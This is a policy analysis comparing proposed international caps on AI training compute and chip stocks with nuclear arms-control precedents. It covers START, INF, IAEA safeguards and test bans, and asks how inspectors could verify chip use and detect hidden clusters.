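One reader of the proposal objected online that sixteen chips is too low a limit. The largest training runs so far have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate, and have not caused a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s running at half their 16-bit speed would take 1,981 years to do that much computation. The reader allowed for a tenfold improvement in algorithms and calculated that 64 chips would still need about 50 years to match today's best models, which seemed safe enough to the reader.

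A co-author of the draft replied that the disagreement is mostly about the training cap. The cap of 10^24 FLOP is 1/500 of the reader's starting point. The co-author also thought that the calculation should assume the faster 8-bit format, which would halve the reader's times.

The reply is right about the source of the disagreement. A cluster of 64 H100s could reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about six months, which is short enough to tempt a patient violator. That cap therefore requires a limit fairly close to sixteen chips, so anyone who wants hobbyists and universities to keep larger clusters has to argue for a higher cap. The reader also allowed little for better algorithms. At the draft's assumed rate of threefold a year, algorithms improve tenfold in about two years, so the 50-year figure holds only if the research ban works almost perfectly.

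Scher and colleagues think the limit may have to fall from sixteen H100-equivalents to eight. That would double the time needed for a secret training run, but it would also make clusters even harder to find. A lower limit would also affect more people, although very few individuals own even sixteen H100s.

No arsenal treaty required negotiators to calculate how small a hidden stock had to be, as a chip limit does. The START I ceiling of 6,000 warheads was a negotiated number, and a state gained little by hiding a dozen more. With a few thousand hidden chips, a state can complete a training run at the compute cap within days. START I is good evidence that rivals will exchange lists, but it doesn't show how many unlisted chips a limit could tolerate.

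### A production limit instead of a ceiling

Article V allows a country to own any quantity of AI chips if it declares them and accepts monitoring, whereas START I set ceilings on warheads and delivery vehicles.

Article VI comes closer to a ceiling. It puts chip factories under monitoring so that inspectors can track each new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Countries in the agreement can normally buy chips from one another, but a sale of chip-making equipment needs the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country left the agreement.

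The last paragraph of Article VI lets the Executive Council limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing a stockpile that a government could use for a breakout.

A limit on production eventually limits the stock. If factories may make two million H100-equivalents a year and a chip lasts four years, the world's stock will settle at about eight million. But this ceiling would apply to the whole world, with no shares for particular countries, and the council does not have to set one. It acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could block any limit.

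The nuclear agreement most like this is SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers but allowed replacements. Scher and colleagues cite SALT I for its protection of satellites but do not mention this similarity. It might also have been useful to them as a warning, because a single missile can carry several warheads aimed at different targets, so each side could add warheads without breaking the freeze. Article VI refers to the number of AI chips. If the council limited that number and manufacturers made each chip faster, total computing power would keep growing. A limit measured in H100-equivalents would avoid the problem, and the draft's ban on research into more efficient chips would reduce it.

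For Article VI, Scher and colleagues cite precedents for monitoring factories and restricting sales. The main one is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a whole class of missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors could monitor the exits of plants that had once made such missiles. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it.

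The method depends on missiles being large. Baker notes that the monitors watched a few designated exits and could ignore any object too small to hold a banned missile. AI chips, however, fit in a suitcase, and Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to judge a chip's abilities from the outside. A chip factory would therefore need controls on everything that leaves, including what its staff carry home.

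On the other hand, there are few chip factories to watch. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023. This is an advantage over nuclear arms control because, as Baker points out, uranium sources and processing plants are much more spread out.

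Scher and colleagues deliberately left out a ceiling on chips. They think large training runs can be prevented by ensuring either that nobody has the chips or that nobody uses them for training. They prefer the second option because it would let people keep using existing AI systems, which need the same chips.

Keeping the chips makes a breakout faster. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could pass the training cap in under three hours and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days. If the world had destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, the same government might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, but they think inspectors could track chips and check their use well enough that the extra delay does not clearly justify switching everything off.

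START I also left each side with a reserve, because it did not count warheads in storage. But each country already had enough deployed weapons to retaliate, so a rival that brought warheads out of storage would have gained only a limited advantage. If a country could build a superintelligence in a few weeks with properly declared chips, a register of those chips would not protect anyone. Protection would depend on inspectors noticing at once and other governments being ready to act within days.

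### Chips as weapons, uranium or centrifuges

In a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher likens a promise to decommission a data centre to the promises to decommission nuclear weapons under the START treaties. In both cases, each side wants to check that the other has kept its promise. If chips are treated as weapons, like warheads, every chip adds to its owner's strength even when nobody is using it. Each side would therefore have the same maximum and destroy any surplus in front of witnesses.

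Other proposals compare chips with nuclear material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", which means knowing where they are and keeping them away from rogue actors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a registry that follows each chip from the factory to its destruction, and compares it to nuclear material accountancy. Under that system, states report their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the figures.

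The rule for uranium differs from the rule for warheads. A country without nuclear weapons may hold as much uranium as its power stations need, and it breaks the rules if it hides some or diverts it to a weapon. Under this model, a country could hold a large stock of chips without breaking the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies this model in its proposed "Secure Chips Agreement". Members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that had not passed inspection. States that did pass could buy chips and accumulate large amounts of computing power, with no limit on how many chips they held.

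Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compares chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, rather than to the uranium itself. Shavit observes that the same types of centrifuge can produce uranium for power stations or for bombs, depending on how long they run and how their owner arranges them. In the comparison, the forbidden product is a trained model. The comparison fits well because the amount of computation used in training, like the output of an enrichment plant, depends on the number of machines, their speed and their running time.

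Inspectors need to know what the chips have been doing as well as where they are, and Shavit's plan is mostly about how to find out what they have been doing. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would then check that repeating the recorded training would produce the saved copies, so that a developer could not pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one. Countries that make chips would account for each one sold, to prevent anyone from building up a hidden stock.

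Shavit admits that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find or modify them. Because of these chips, the system could detect only training runs above a certain size. Article V is meant to remove that minimum by finding the old chips as well.

Baker compares all these systems as forms of accounting and finds that chips are harder to track than nuclear material in some ways and easier in others. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation, and enrichment scatters tiny particles that inspectors can collect from surfaces. Chips leave no such traces, but they come in whole units with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them as they count missiles instead of weighing and sampling a bulk material.

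To show that chip accounting is feasible, Baker sketches a system that takes methods from both kinds of treaty. It uses serial numbers and monitored factory exits, as the missile treaties did. Inspectors would also check factory floor plans for secret rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, and look for purchases of materials that the declared output cannot explain. At data centres, they would use Shavit's method of picking serial numbers at random from the register and asking the operator to produce those chips.

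Random checks of this kind are efficient. Suppose a data centre lists 100,000 chips and its operator has secretly removed 1,000. Inspectors who ask to see 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Timing is the harder problem, because 1,000 H100s can reach the training cap in twelve days. The register under Article V can be 90 days out of date, so inspections would have to be much more frequent than the updates, or cameras and seals would have to cover the time between visits.

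Article V is closer to uranium accounting than to an arsenal ceiling, despite the references to START I. It lets countries keep a technology with peaceful uses on condition that they declare it and let inspectors in. When Scher and colleagues discuss how inspectors would check the use of chips, they say that the idea matches IAEA safeguards. START I is still a sound precedent for exchanging lists with a rival, but readers who know it mainly as a treaty that cut arsenals could misunderstand what the draft would do to chips.

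The comparison with centrifuges could support a ceiling on chips, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent. The deal limited the number of centrifuges Iran could run. Baker describes how the IAEA was also to monitor the places where Iran made centrifuges and stored its surplus ones. This cap is closer to a chip ceiling than anything in START I because it applied to machines with both civilian and military uses. But the deal is a discouraging model for the United States and China. Several powers negotiated the limits with one much weaker country in return for sanctions relief, most of the special monitoring was due to expire after 10 to 25 years, and the parties eventually abandoned the deal.

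### Proposals to cap total computing power

Several proposals sound as if they would cap a country's total computing power but limit something else. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the treaty by Miotti and Wasil, caps training, not stocks of chips. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, so it too starts by limiting what developers may build. A registry proposed by the think tank CFG would record large concentrations of computing power and publish the world total each year, with a forecast of its growth. CFG's *Enhancing global AI governance* cites as precedents the reporting rules in a 2023 US executive order on AI and the rules that make banks verify their customers' identities, rather than any arms treaty.

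Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further and proposes limits on the computation used to run AI models as well as to train them. Countries that host advanced chip manufacturing, including the United States and China, would set up an agency modelled on the IAEA. Chip holders would report their computation to the agency, and later the hardware would report it directly. The agency and its member states would agree on limits, which would then have legal force in each state.

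The IAEA is a good precedent for the reporting but a poor one for the limits, because it checks what states do with nuclear material and has no power to set a binding maximum for them all. States negotiated the limits in nuclear arms control directly with each other, as with the 6,000 warheads of START I. An agency that could propose new limits whenever technology changed would be useful for AI, where fixed numbers go out of date quickly, but it would be a new kind of institution.

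*Keep the Future Human* also describes how hardware could enforce limits. A chip could be licensed for a certain amount of computation and stop when it had used this up, until the licensing authority renewed its permission. The hardware could also keep a model from running faster than the authority allowed. A missile treaty could not have used such a rule, because withholding permission does not make a warhead less powerful.

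Scher and colleagues include a milder version in Article VII of their draft, which covers the use of chips in declared facilities. The Coalition Technical Body may restrict the speed of chips or of the connections between them. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so slow connections would let a data centre serve existing models while making a large training run impractical. In the formula, Article V restricts the number of unmonitored chips, and Article VII can reduce the speed and utilisation of monitored ones. A country's usable computing power for training could therefore fall substantially even if it kept all its chips.

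Limits on cables are possible now, but most limits inside the chip have yet to be developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and lack functional prototypes. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on inspectors at the site or on turning the chips off.

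A US export rule issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 is the closest any government has come to capping other countries' chips. The rule, since withdrawn, limited how much AI computing power companies could export to most countries. It set numerical limits on national stocks, at least for imported chips, but those countries had not agreed to the limits, and the United States set none for itself. The rule was therefore more like nuclear suppliers' controls on sales of sensitive equipment than like START I, in which both sides accepted the same ceiling.

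## What the verification record is used to show

A government that accepts a training cap or a chip limit will want to know whether it could catch a rival who cheats. In 2023 Baker, working mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, looked for an answer in the history of nuclear treaties. Baker drew on a nonproliferation textbook and the treaty texts for inspection methods. Baker judged how well those methods worked mainly from reports by the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, so some of the evidence about the IAEA's performance comes from the IAEA itself.

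Baker found that the strongest widely used verification system in each of the three treaty groups has had no known major failure, but earlier, weaker systems missed serious violations.

### Failures, detections and doubtful cases

The clear failures all come from the nonproliferation treaties. Under the agreements the IAEA began signing in the early 1970s, its inspectors checked nuclear material at sites a government had declared and had little power to look for undeclared ones. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under these agreements without the inspectors noticing. Iraq came close to building a bomb, and it did the secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Other countries discovered the programme only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

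The IAEA then wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while the protocol applied to it, and inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites there. But Baker calls the protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work, because no state is known to have built a secret nuclear fuel plant under it.

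Test bans depend on instruments that can pick up an explosion from far away. National governments supplied most of these instruments for the early treaties. The organisation preparing for the comprehensive test ban has since been building an international network of 300 sensors that detect waves in the ground, sea and air, and radioactive particles in the air. Verification cost the organisation about $100 million in 2020. The network has detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

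Baker found no clear violation of any test ban, but there is serious doubt about one case. In 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a flash like that of a nuclear explosion, and the evidence is mixed on whether it came from a test by a member of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The international monitoring network did not exist then, so a similar test today would be monitored much better. President Reagan also accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit, but the two governments later resolved the concerns.

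Verification of the arsenal treaties became more intrusive. Under SALT I, each side could check compliance only by its own national technical means, such as satellites, because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. The INF Treaty, START I and New START added exchanges of data on where each side kept its missiles, and yearly quotas of 10 to 28 inspections, which mostly involved counting and measuring.

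The one allegation of serious, secret cheating under those three treaties came in 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a missile with a forbidden range. The United States later withdrew from the treaty. American officials said they had raised the matter about five years after development began, and that Russia needed roughly two more years to finish testing. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth as many intermediate-range missiles as the Soviet Union had before the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate.

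### How much a clean record proves

The record is less conclusive than it sounds because so few states are known to have cheated. A sensor network with a 61 percent chance of detecting any one test would still detect all six North Korean tests about one time in twenty. North Korea also announced its tests and had never signed the comprehensive ban, so the detections did not test whether the network could catch a state hiding a violation. The physics of seismic waves is a better reason to trust the network than these six detections.

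Baker acknowledges that the systems for verifying arsenal limits are untested against the worst violation, which would be to keep far more weapons than a treaty allowed. Governments may not have tried this because they expected to be caught, or because they did not want the extra weapons. In 2002, the United States and Russia agreed to further cuts in a treaty with no verification methods of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently check Russian compliance once START I expired, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because its arsenal was expensive to maintain. AI developers are under no such pressure to cut back, so there would probably be more attempts to cheat on an AI agreement.

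Detection must also be fast enough to matter. A five-year delay did little harm in the INF case because Russia needed about seven years to develop and test the missile. The IAEA spaces its routine inspections one, three or twelve months apart, depending on the material, to catch a diversion before a state can finish a weapon. Under the draft's training cap, the deadline for noticing 1,000 missing H100s would be twelve days, and no nuclear verification system has a record of catching violations that quickly.

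Inspectors have also relied heavily on outside help to find undeclared nuclear facilities. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be such facilities. Tips from national intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In Iraq, the IAEA used exceptional powers that the United Nations Security Council gave it after the Gulf War. An agency searching for hidden data centres would probably need similar help.

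### Difficulties that states have already managed

Baker applies this history only to rules on large-scale training, and assumes that mechanisms built into the chips would help inspectors check compliance. For example, a rule might require an independent auditor to approve any training run with high-risk characteristics, such as using computation above some high threshold.

Past negotiations suggest that the main obstacles to verifying an AI agreement would be secrecy, cost and a lack of legal precedent. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, states could reduce each of these to a level that was "manageable" in the nuclear case. Baker calls a difficulty manageable if states adopted a nuclear verification system that worked despite a similar or greater difficulty.

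The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons, which is at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through a soft cover that hid the warheads' technical details. The equivalent for chips would confirm what a chip had been doing without revealing the model or the data.

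Baker estimates that IAEA inspections interrupt enough electricity generation to cost 0.002 percent of world output. Inspections of AI chips might cost 0.006 percent, based on assumptions that deliberately overstate the burden.

The advice drawn from legal precedent is to start with limited inspections. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors, then expanded to all declared facilities, and decades later began to look for secret ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones.

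The argument about secrecy is the weakest because it depends on engineers first developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing private data. Nuclear history shows that governments will accept inspectors near their secrets when such protections exist, but not that anyone can build them for chips. Baker answers that the technical problems are mostly about privacy and efficiency, and that the list of necessary preparations already includes them. That answer is consistent, but the historical evidence still doesn't cover the hardest engineering.

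The cost estimate also depends on the size of the violation. Baker assumes that a violator would need 10,000 chips for a year, but 1,000 H100s could pass the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues in twelve days. With a tenth as many chips to find, inspectors would have to check ten times as many to have the same chance of finding one. They would also have to check thirty times as often, because the violation could take twelve days instead of a year. The cost would rise about 300-fold, to nearly 2 percent of world output. The true figure would be far lower, since Baker's calculation treats AI chips as the whole world economy, and cameras and seals could replace many of the checks. Even so, the comparison with the IAEA is much less reassuring for a low cap than for a high one.

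Starting small also has a drawback. Nuclear verification improved largely because it failed, and governments accepted the Additional Protocol after seeing how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear weapon. Scher and colleagues think that a breakout to superintelligence must not happen even once, so governments could not learn from a failure like that under the agreement they propose. They suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. That sequence follows nuclear history, but the weak early stages would have to come before AI is dangerous enough for a single failure to be catastrophic.

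### Explosions, missiles and computations

Baker lists several similarities between nuclear arms control and AI governance. In both, much of the equipment has legitimate uses as well as forbidden ones, and even a compliant site holds sensitive information. The rules have to cover companies as well as governments, and a powerful state might work hard to evade them.

Governments negotiated nuclear verification after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some AI risks were still speculative when Baker wrote. The technical differences are harder to overcome than this political one. AI has no obvious counterpart to environmental sampling, the collection of particles left by uranium enrichment. AI inspectors might also have to use limited access to code, hardware or models to work out what a chip has been computing, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do.

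AI training leaves no telltale trace, which weakens the comparison with test bans more than the comparison with nonproliferation, where environmental sampling is mainly used. An underground explosion sends out waves that reach instruments in other countries, so a government can detect a test without the tester's permission. A training run uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so does running existing models for customers, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow. Outsiders might estimate how much computation a site could perform, but not how much of it went into training one model.

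*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly concludes that national technical means can reveal large AI facilities and unusual patterns in energy use, chip imports and payments, but are poor at finding violations in software or overcoming determined concealment. On-site inspections give more assurance but need the inspected country's consent. Methods built into hardware could give even more assurance, if governments can deal with the chips already in use.

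The comparison with arsenal treaties is stronger because inspectors can count chips as they count missiles, but it is weaker for hidden stocks. START inspectors visited only declared sites, and the parties relied on satellites and other intelligence to look for secret ones. Chips are much smaller than missiles and give off no signal when switched off, so hidden chips would be harder to find.

Counting chips, even perfectly, would not be enough to enforce a training cap, because the cap limits how chips are used. A missile counted towards the START ceiling whether or not anyone fired it, so inspectors did not need to know how it was being used. The verification methods of arsenal treaties would therefore suit a ceiling on the number of chips better than the draft's requirement to monitor their use.

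The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions is the closest test-ban precedent for placing inspectors at a declared AI training run. It requires its two parties to exchange data about planned explosions, and it allows inspectors on site when an explosion's planned size is close enough to the treaty's limit. Depending on the explosion, the inspectors may set up local seismic instruments and electrical equipment to measure its size.

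START I required each side to share data from missile flight tests, which helped the other side check how many warheads a new missile could carry. It also banned encryption and other practices that would hide the data, with 11 exceptions a year. Scher and colleagues cite this data sharing as a precedent for monitoring how chips are used.

Both rules had a safeguard that AI lacks. Seismic instruments could detect an undeclared explosion and radar could track an undeclared missile flight, so a government could not hide either event just by not declaring it. To rule out an undeclared training run, inspectors would have to account for how every large group of chips was used over time.

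### Later versions of the lesson

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five arrangements for lessons about AI: the IAEA, the START treaties, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. They did not include a test ban. For each, they described its purpose, powers and governance, and a case where a state may have broken the rules.

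Their first lesson is that verification is essential. The best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal means of verification. The Soviet Union belonged to the convention but ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. The programme employed more than 50,000 people, and Western governments learned its true size from scientists who defected.

The other cases suggest that verification is not enough by itself, and some suggest that states will promise restraint without it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons despite one of the strongest inspection systems in arms control. The convention's members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's vetoes in the Security Council helped prevent stronger action.

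Russia stopped inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Russia and the United States both said they would still keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and missiles. If they did, the ceilings held for more than three years after inspections stopped, until the treaty expired. But without inspections, it was harder for either country to be sure that the other was complying.

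Credit for a detection is also hard to assign. Wasil and colleagues write that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, but Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had told the IAEA first. On either account, the inspectors did not discover the programme themselves.

Baker returned to the subject with Kulp and other colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They adapted a framework that the IAEA uses and interviewed 18 experts. They divide verification into four questions: whether the developer did the computing it declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether the declared data centres did any other large-scale work, and whether there are hidden data centres. A cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

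The proposal is to build six "layers" of verification, each able in principle to answer all four questions independently of the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the code and data they have run | Attackers may break the features, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
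| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Some of the methods of analysis do not exist yet |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Investigators question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
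| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The new study is more cautious about chips than Baker's 2023 study, which centred on mechanisms inside them. Those mechanisms are now one of six layers. Among their reasons for doubt, Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Hardware security flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

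A proposal for six layers of AI verification concludes that states could eventually become confident in verification, but that cheats will probably be able to get round the three technical layers until much more research is done. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Satellite images, the mainstay of verification under SALT I, are now only a supplement. Nuclear history still supports particular steps, such as escorting inspectors so that they cannot spy, but the case for the whole system now depends on engineering that has not yet been done.

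The six layers may also be unable to enforce the strictest proposals. Baker and colleagues designed them for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s running for 60 days would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's training cap. Baker and colleagues say that ignoring smaller activities could be an advantage, because it limits how far governments can intrude. But it would also leave a large gap in enforcing an agreement that forbids unmonitored clusters of more than 16 chips.

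### Verification by the parties themselves

Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets up the agreement's institutions, and the commentary cites the INF Treaty, START I, START II and New START. Under these treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, checked each other without an international inspectorate. The draft partly follows this model by having the United States and China each run their own verification effort alongside the Coalition Technical Body, which must share everything it learns with both.

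This is a sound use of precedent. Rivals that distrust each other may also distrust an international agency, and the IAEA's dependence on intelligence tips suggests that national agencies would do much of the detecting anyway. START II adds little because it never entered into force, but the other three treaties are enough to support the argument.

The precedent for the Executive Council fits less well. Scher and colleagues say the council emulates the "NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA, which is more than a decade older than the NPT. Wasil and colleagues describe the board as having 35 members, 22 of them elected. The Executive Council would instead start with two states, each with a veto.

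A closer model is the commission that START I created to settle compliance disputes, in which American and Soviet (later Russian) officials decided by consensus. That commission resolved its disputes, but a two-member body that needs consensus cannot act if one member stays away. New START's version of the commission had not met since October 2021 when the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023.

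Scher and colleagues' draft provides for cameras, mechanisms on chips and inspectors inside data centres. They do not think it would be enough to monitor the gates, as the INF Treaty did at missile plants, because power use, heat and network traffic give only clues about what is happening inside. New START had already dropped this kind of permanent monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

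The commentary cites the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and American regulators, who keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. These precedents show that constant monitoring of private industry is practical. However, a camera that can confirm nobody has moved a store of uranium would reveal little about AI computations, because a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing.

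The draft's provision for suspected secret sites has a more serious problem, because the missile treaties' inspection quotas were for visits to declared sites. Article X allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each country, which is within the range of 10 to 28 that Baker gives for those quotas. Scher and colleagues say they modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, a state inspected under that convention cannot refuse the visit, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop it.

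The draft reverses that rule. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose only members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. They are also the two countries most able to build a superintelligence in secret. Adopting the convention's voting rule would fix this, because an inspection would go ahead unless both members voted to stop it.

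## Proposals that choose other precedents or none

Only a minority of proposals for limiting AI use test bans or arsenal ceilings as precedents. Writers who want a nuclear model more often choose the NPT, in force since 1970, and the IAEA. Others cite the treaty that protects the ozone layer, or bank supervision.

### An NPT and an IAEA for AI

Under the NPT's unequal bargain, the few states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them, while the other parties promised not to acquire any and could have nuclear power under inspection. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would ban the development of superintelligence everywhere. A note to its preamble cites the NPT's 191 parties and its principle that all of them should share the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology.

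In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge applies the bargain to AI, starting with regulation inside each country. A company planning a training run above a threshold, usually 10^26 FLOP, would have to notify its government. Later it might also have to show that the run was acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power plant does. An International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would harmonize national rules, monitor compliance, promote research and share the benefits of AI.

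The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to submit to all this by making imports of advanced chips depend on the agency's certification. Belfield would build the system in stages. The agency would begin by testing models and try out data centre inspections only at the end. The chip agreement would begin with a unique number and a register entry for each advanced chip, then add random audits, and later rely on features built into the hardware.

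Belfield's plan would give chips to countries with no leading AI company, which matters if a dangerous model could come from anywhere. Arsenal ceilings such as START I offered nothing comparable to states without nuclear weapons, which had no part in them. The plan also provides permanent inspectors who work for all the members. START's inspectors worked for the two rivals and visited only each other's sites, whereas the IAEA inspects facilities in dozens of countries, many of which could never afford to check on their neighbours themselves.

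Belfield thinks the nuclear model suits AI because frontier training is expensive and hard to hide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear exports. Belfield projects that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP could be possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply.

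That argument works only for a high threshold. The MIRI draft would forbid a run 200,000 times smaller than Belfield's example for 2030. Such a run would be much easier to hide, so an IAEA for AI could check Belfield's rules far more easily than MIRI's cap.

Belfield's threshold is also meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier models, whereas a training cap has to fall to stay equally strict. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could match this year's 10^26 FLOP model next year with 10^25 FLOP and escape the extra scrutiny. That may be acceptable if governments mainly want to examine each new level of ability as it appears, but it would defeat an agreement meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger.

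The main objection to the nonproliferation model is that AI does not divide into peaceful and dangerous uses as nuclear technology does. A country can run power stations without building bombs, so the NPT could offer electricity in exchange for giving up weapons. Scher argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a more powerful AI system is also a more dangerous one. An agency that shared the benefits of the best models might therefore spread the technology it was supposed to contain.

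Belfield's plan addresses this by applying special scrutiny only to the largest training runs. Countries could use their chips for almost everything else while the agency monitored a handful of very large projects. This is reasonable as long as the danger remains confined to the largest runs. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if scaling up stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved significantly (they have since improved quickly), or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

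The bargain also does little to restrain the leading states. The last of Belfield's four institutions is a partnership in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs. People who fear superintelligence regardless of who builds it need a rule that binds those states above all. The threat to withhold chips would also stop working against a country that could make its own. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) describes China as determined to erase the American lead in computing power.

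### Several precedents in one talk

Scher gave the FAR.AI talk in August 2025, while the MIRI draft was still in progress. Scher mentions test bans only briefly, as part of a series of American and Soviet agreements that reduced stockpiles, stopped certain kinds of testing and banned certain missiles. Scher then cites the NPT, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

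All of these support the same modest claim that the measures in the proposed treaty "have been done before to some extent". Scher warns the audience not to conclude that such a treaty would be normal or easy. The list is an answer to people who think regulating AI development is too outlandish to discuss, and a varied list serves that purpose better than a single close match.

The talk also models a monitoring agency, which it calls the IAIA, on the IAEA. It models checks between rivals on the START treaties and challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

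The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest in form to a ban on superintelligence, because it forbids states from developing something at all. But it fails one of Scher's own tests for a treaty, which is whether other countries can verify compliance, because it has no formal means of verification. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties together as partial precedents for verification. This is right for all but the biological treaty.

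Scher also lists ways in which AI differs from all these cases. Governments own nuclear weapons, while companies develop AI. People everywhere regard nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as dangerous, but they do not yet agree that AI is. The money at stake is also much greater. By Scher's figures, the market for ozone-destroying chemicals was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to ban them, while NVIDIA alone is worth $4 trillion.

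Those two figures differ by a factor of 400, but they don't measure the same thing, since a company's share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Scher roughly estimates that the AI industry is about thirty times larger. Even if the gap is that much smaller, the Montreal Protocol is much better evidence that governments can phase out a product than that they can restrain an industry as large as AI.

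One of the differences favours an agreement. Nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its builders along with everyone else, so governments ought to find it easier to give up. They have to believe in the danger first, though, and Scher notes that many people do not.

### What AI companies cited in 2026

By June 2026 one of the leading developers was discussing arms control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how much the company's AI models already speed up the development of their successors, and concludes that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The limit is a stop that applies to everyone at once, with no figure set for computation or chips.

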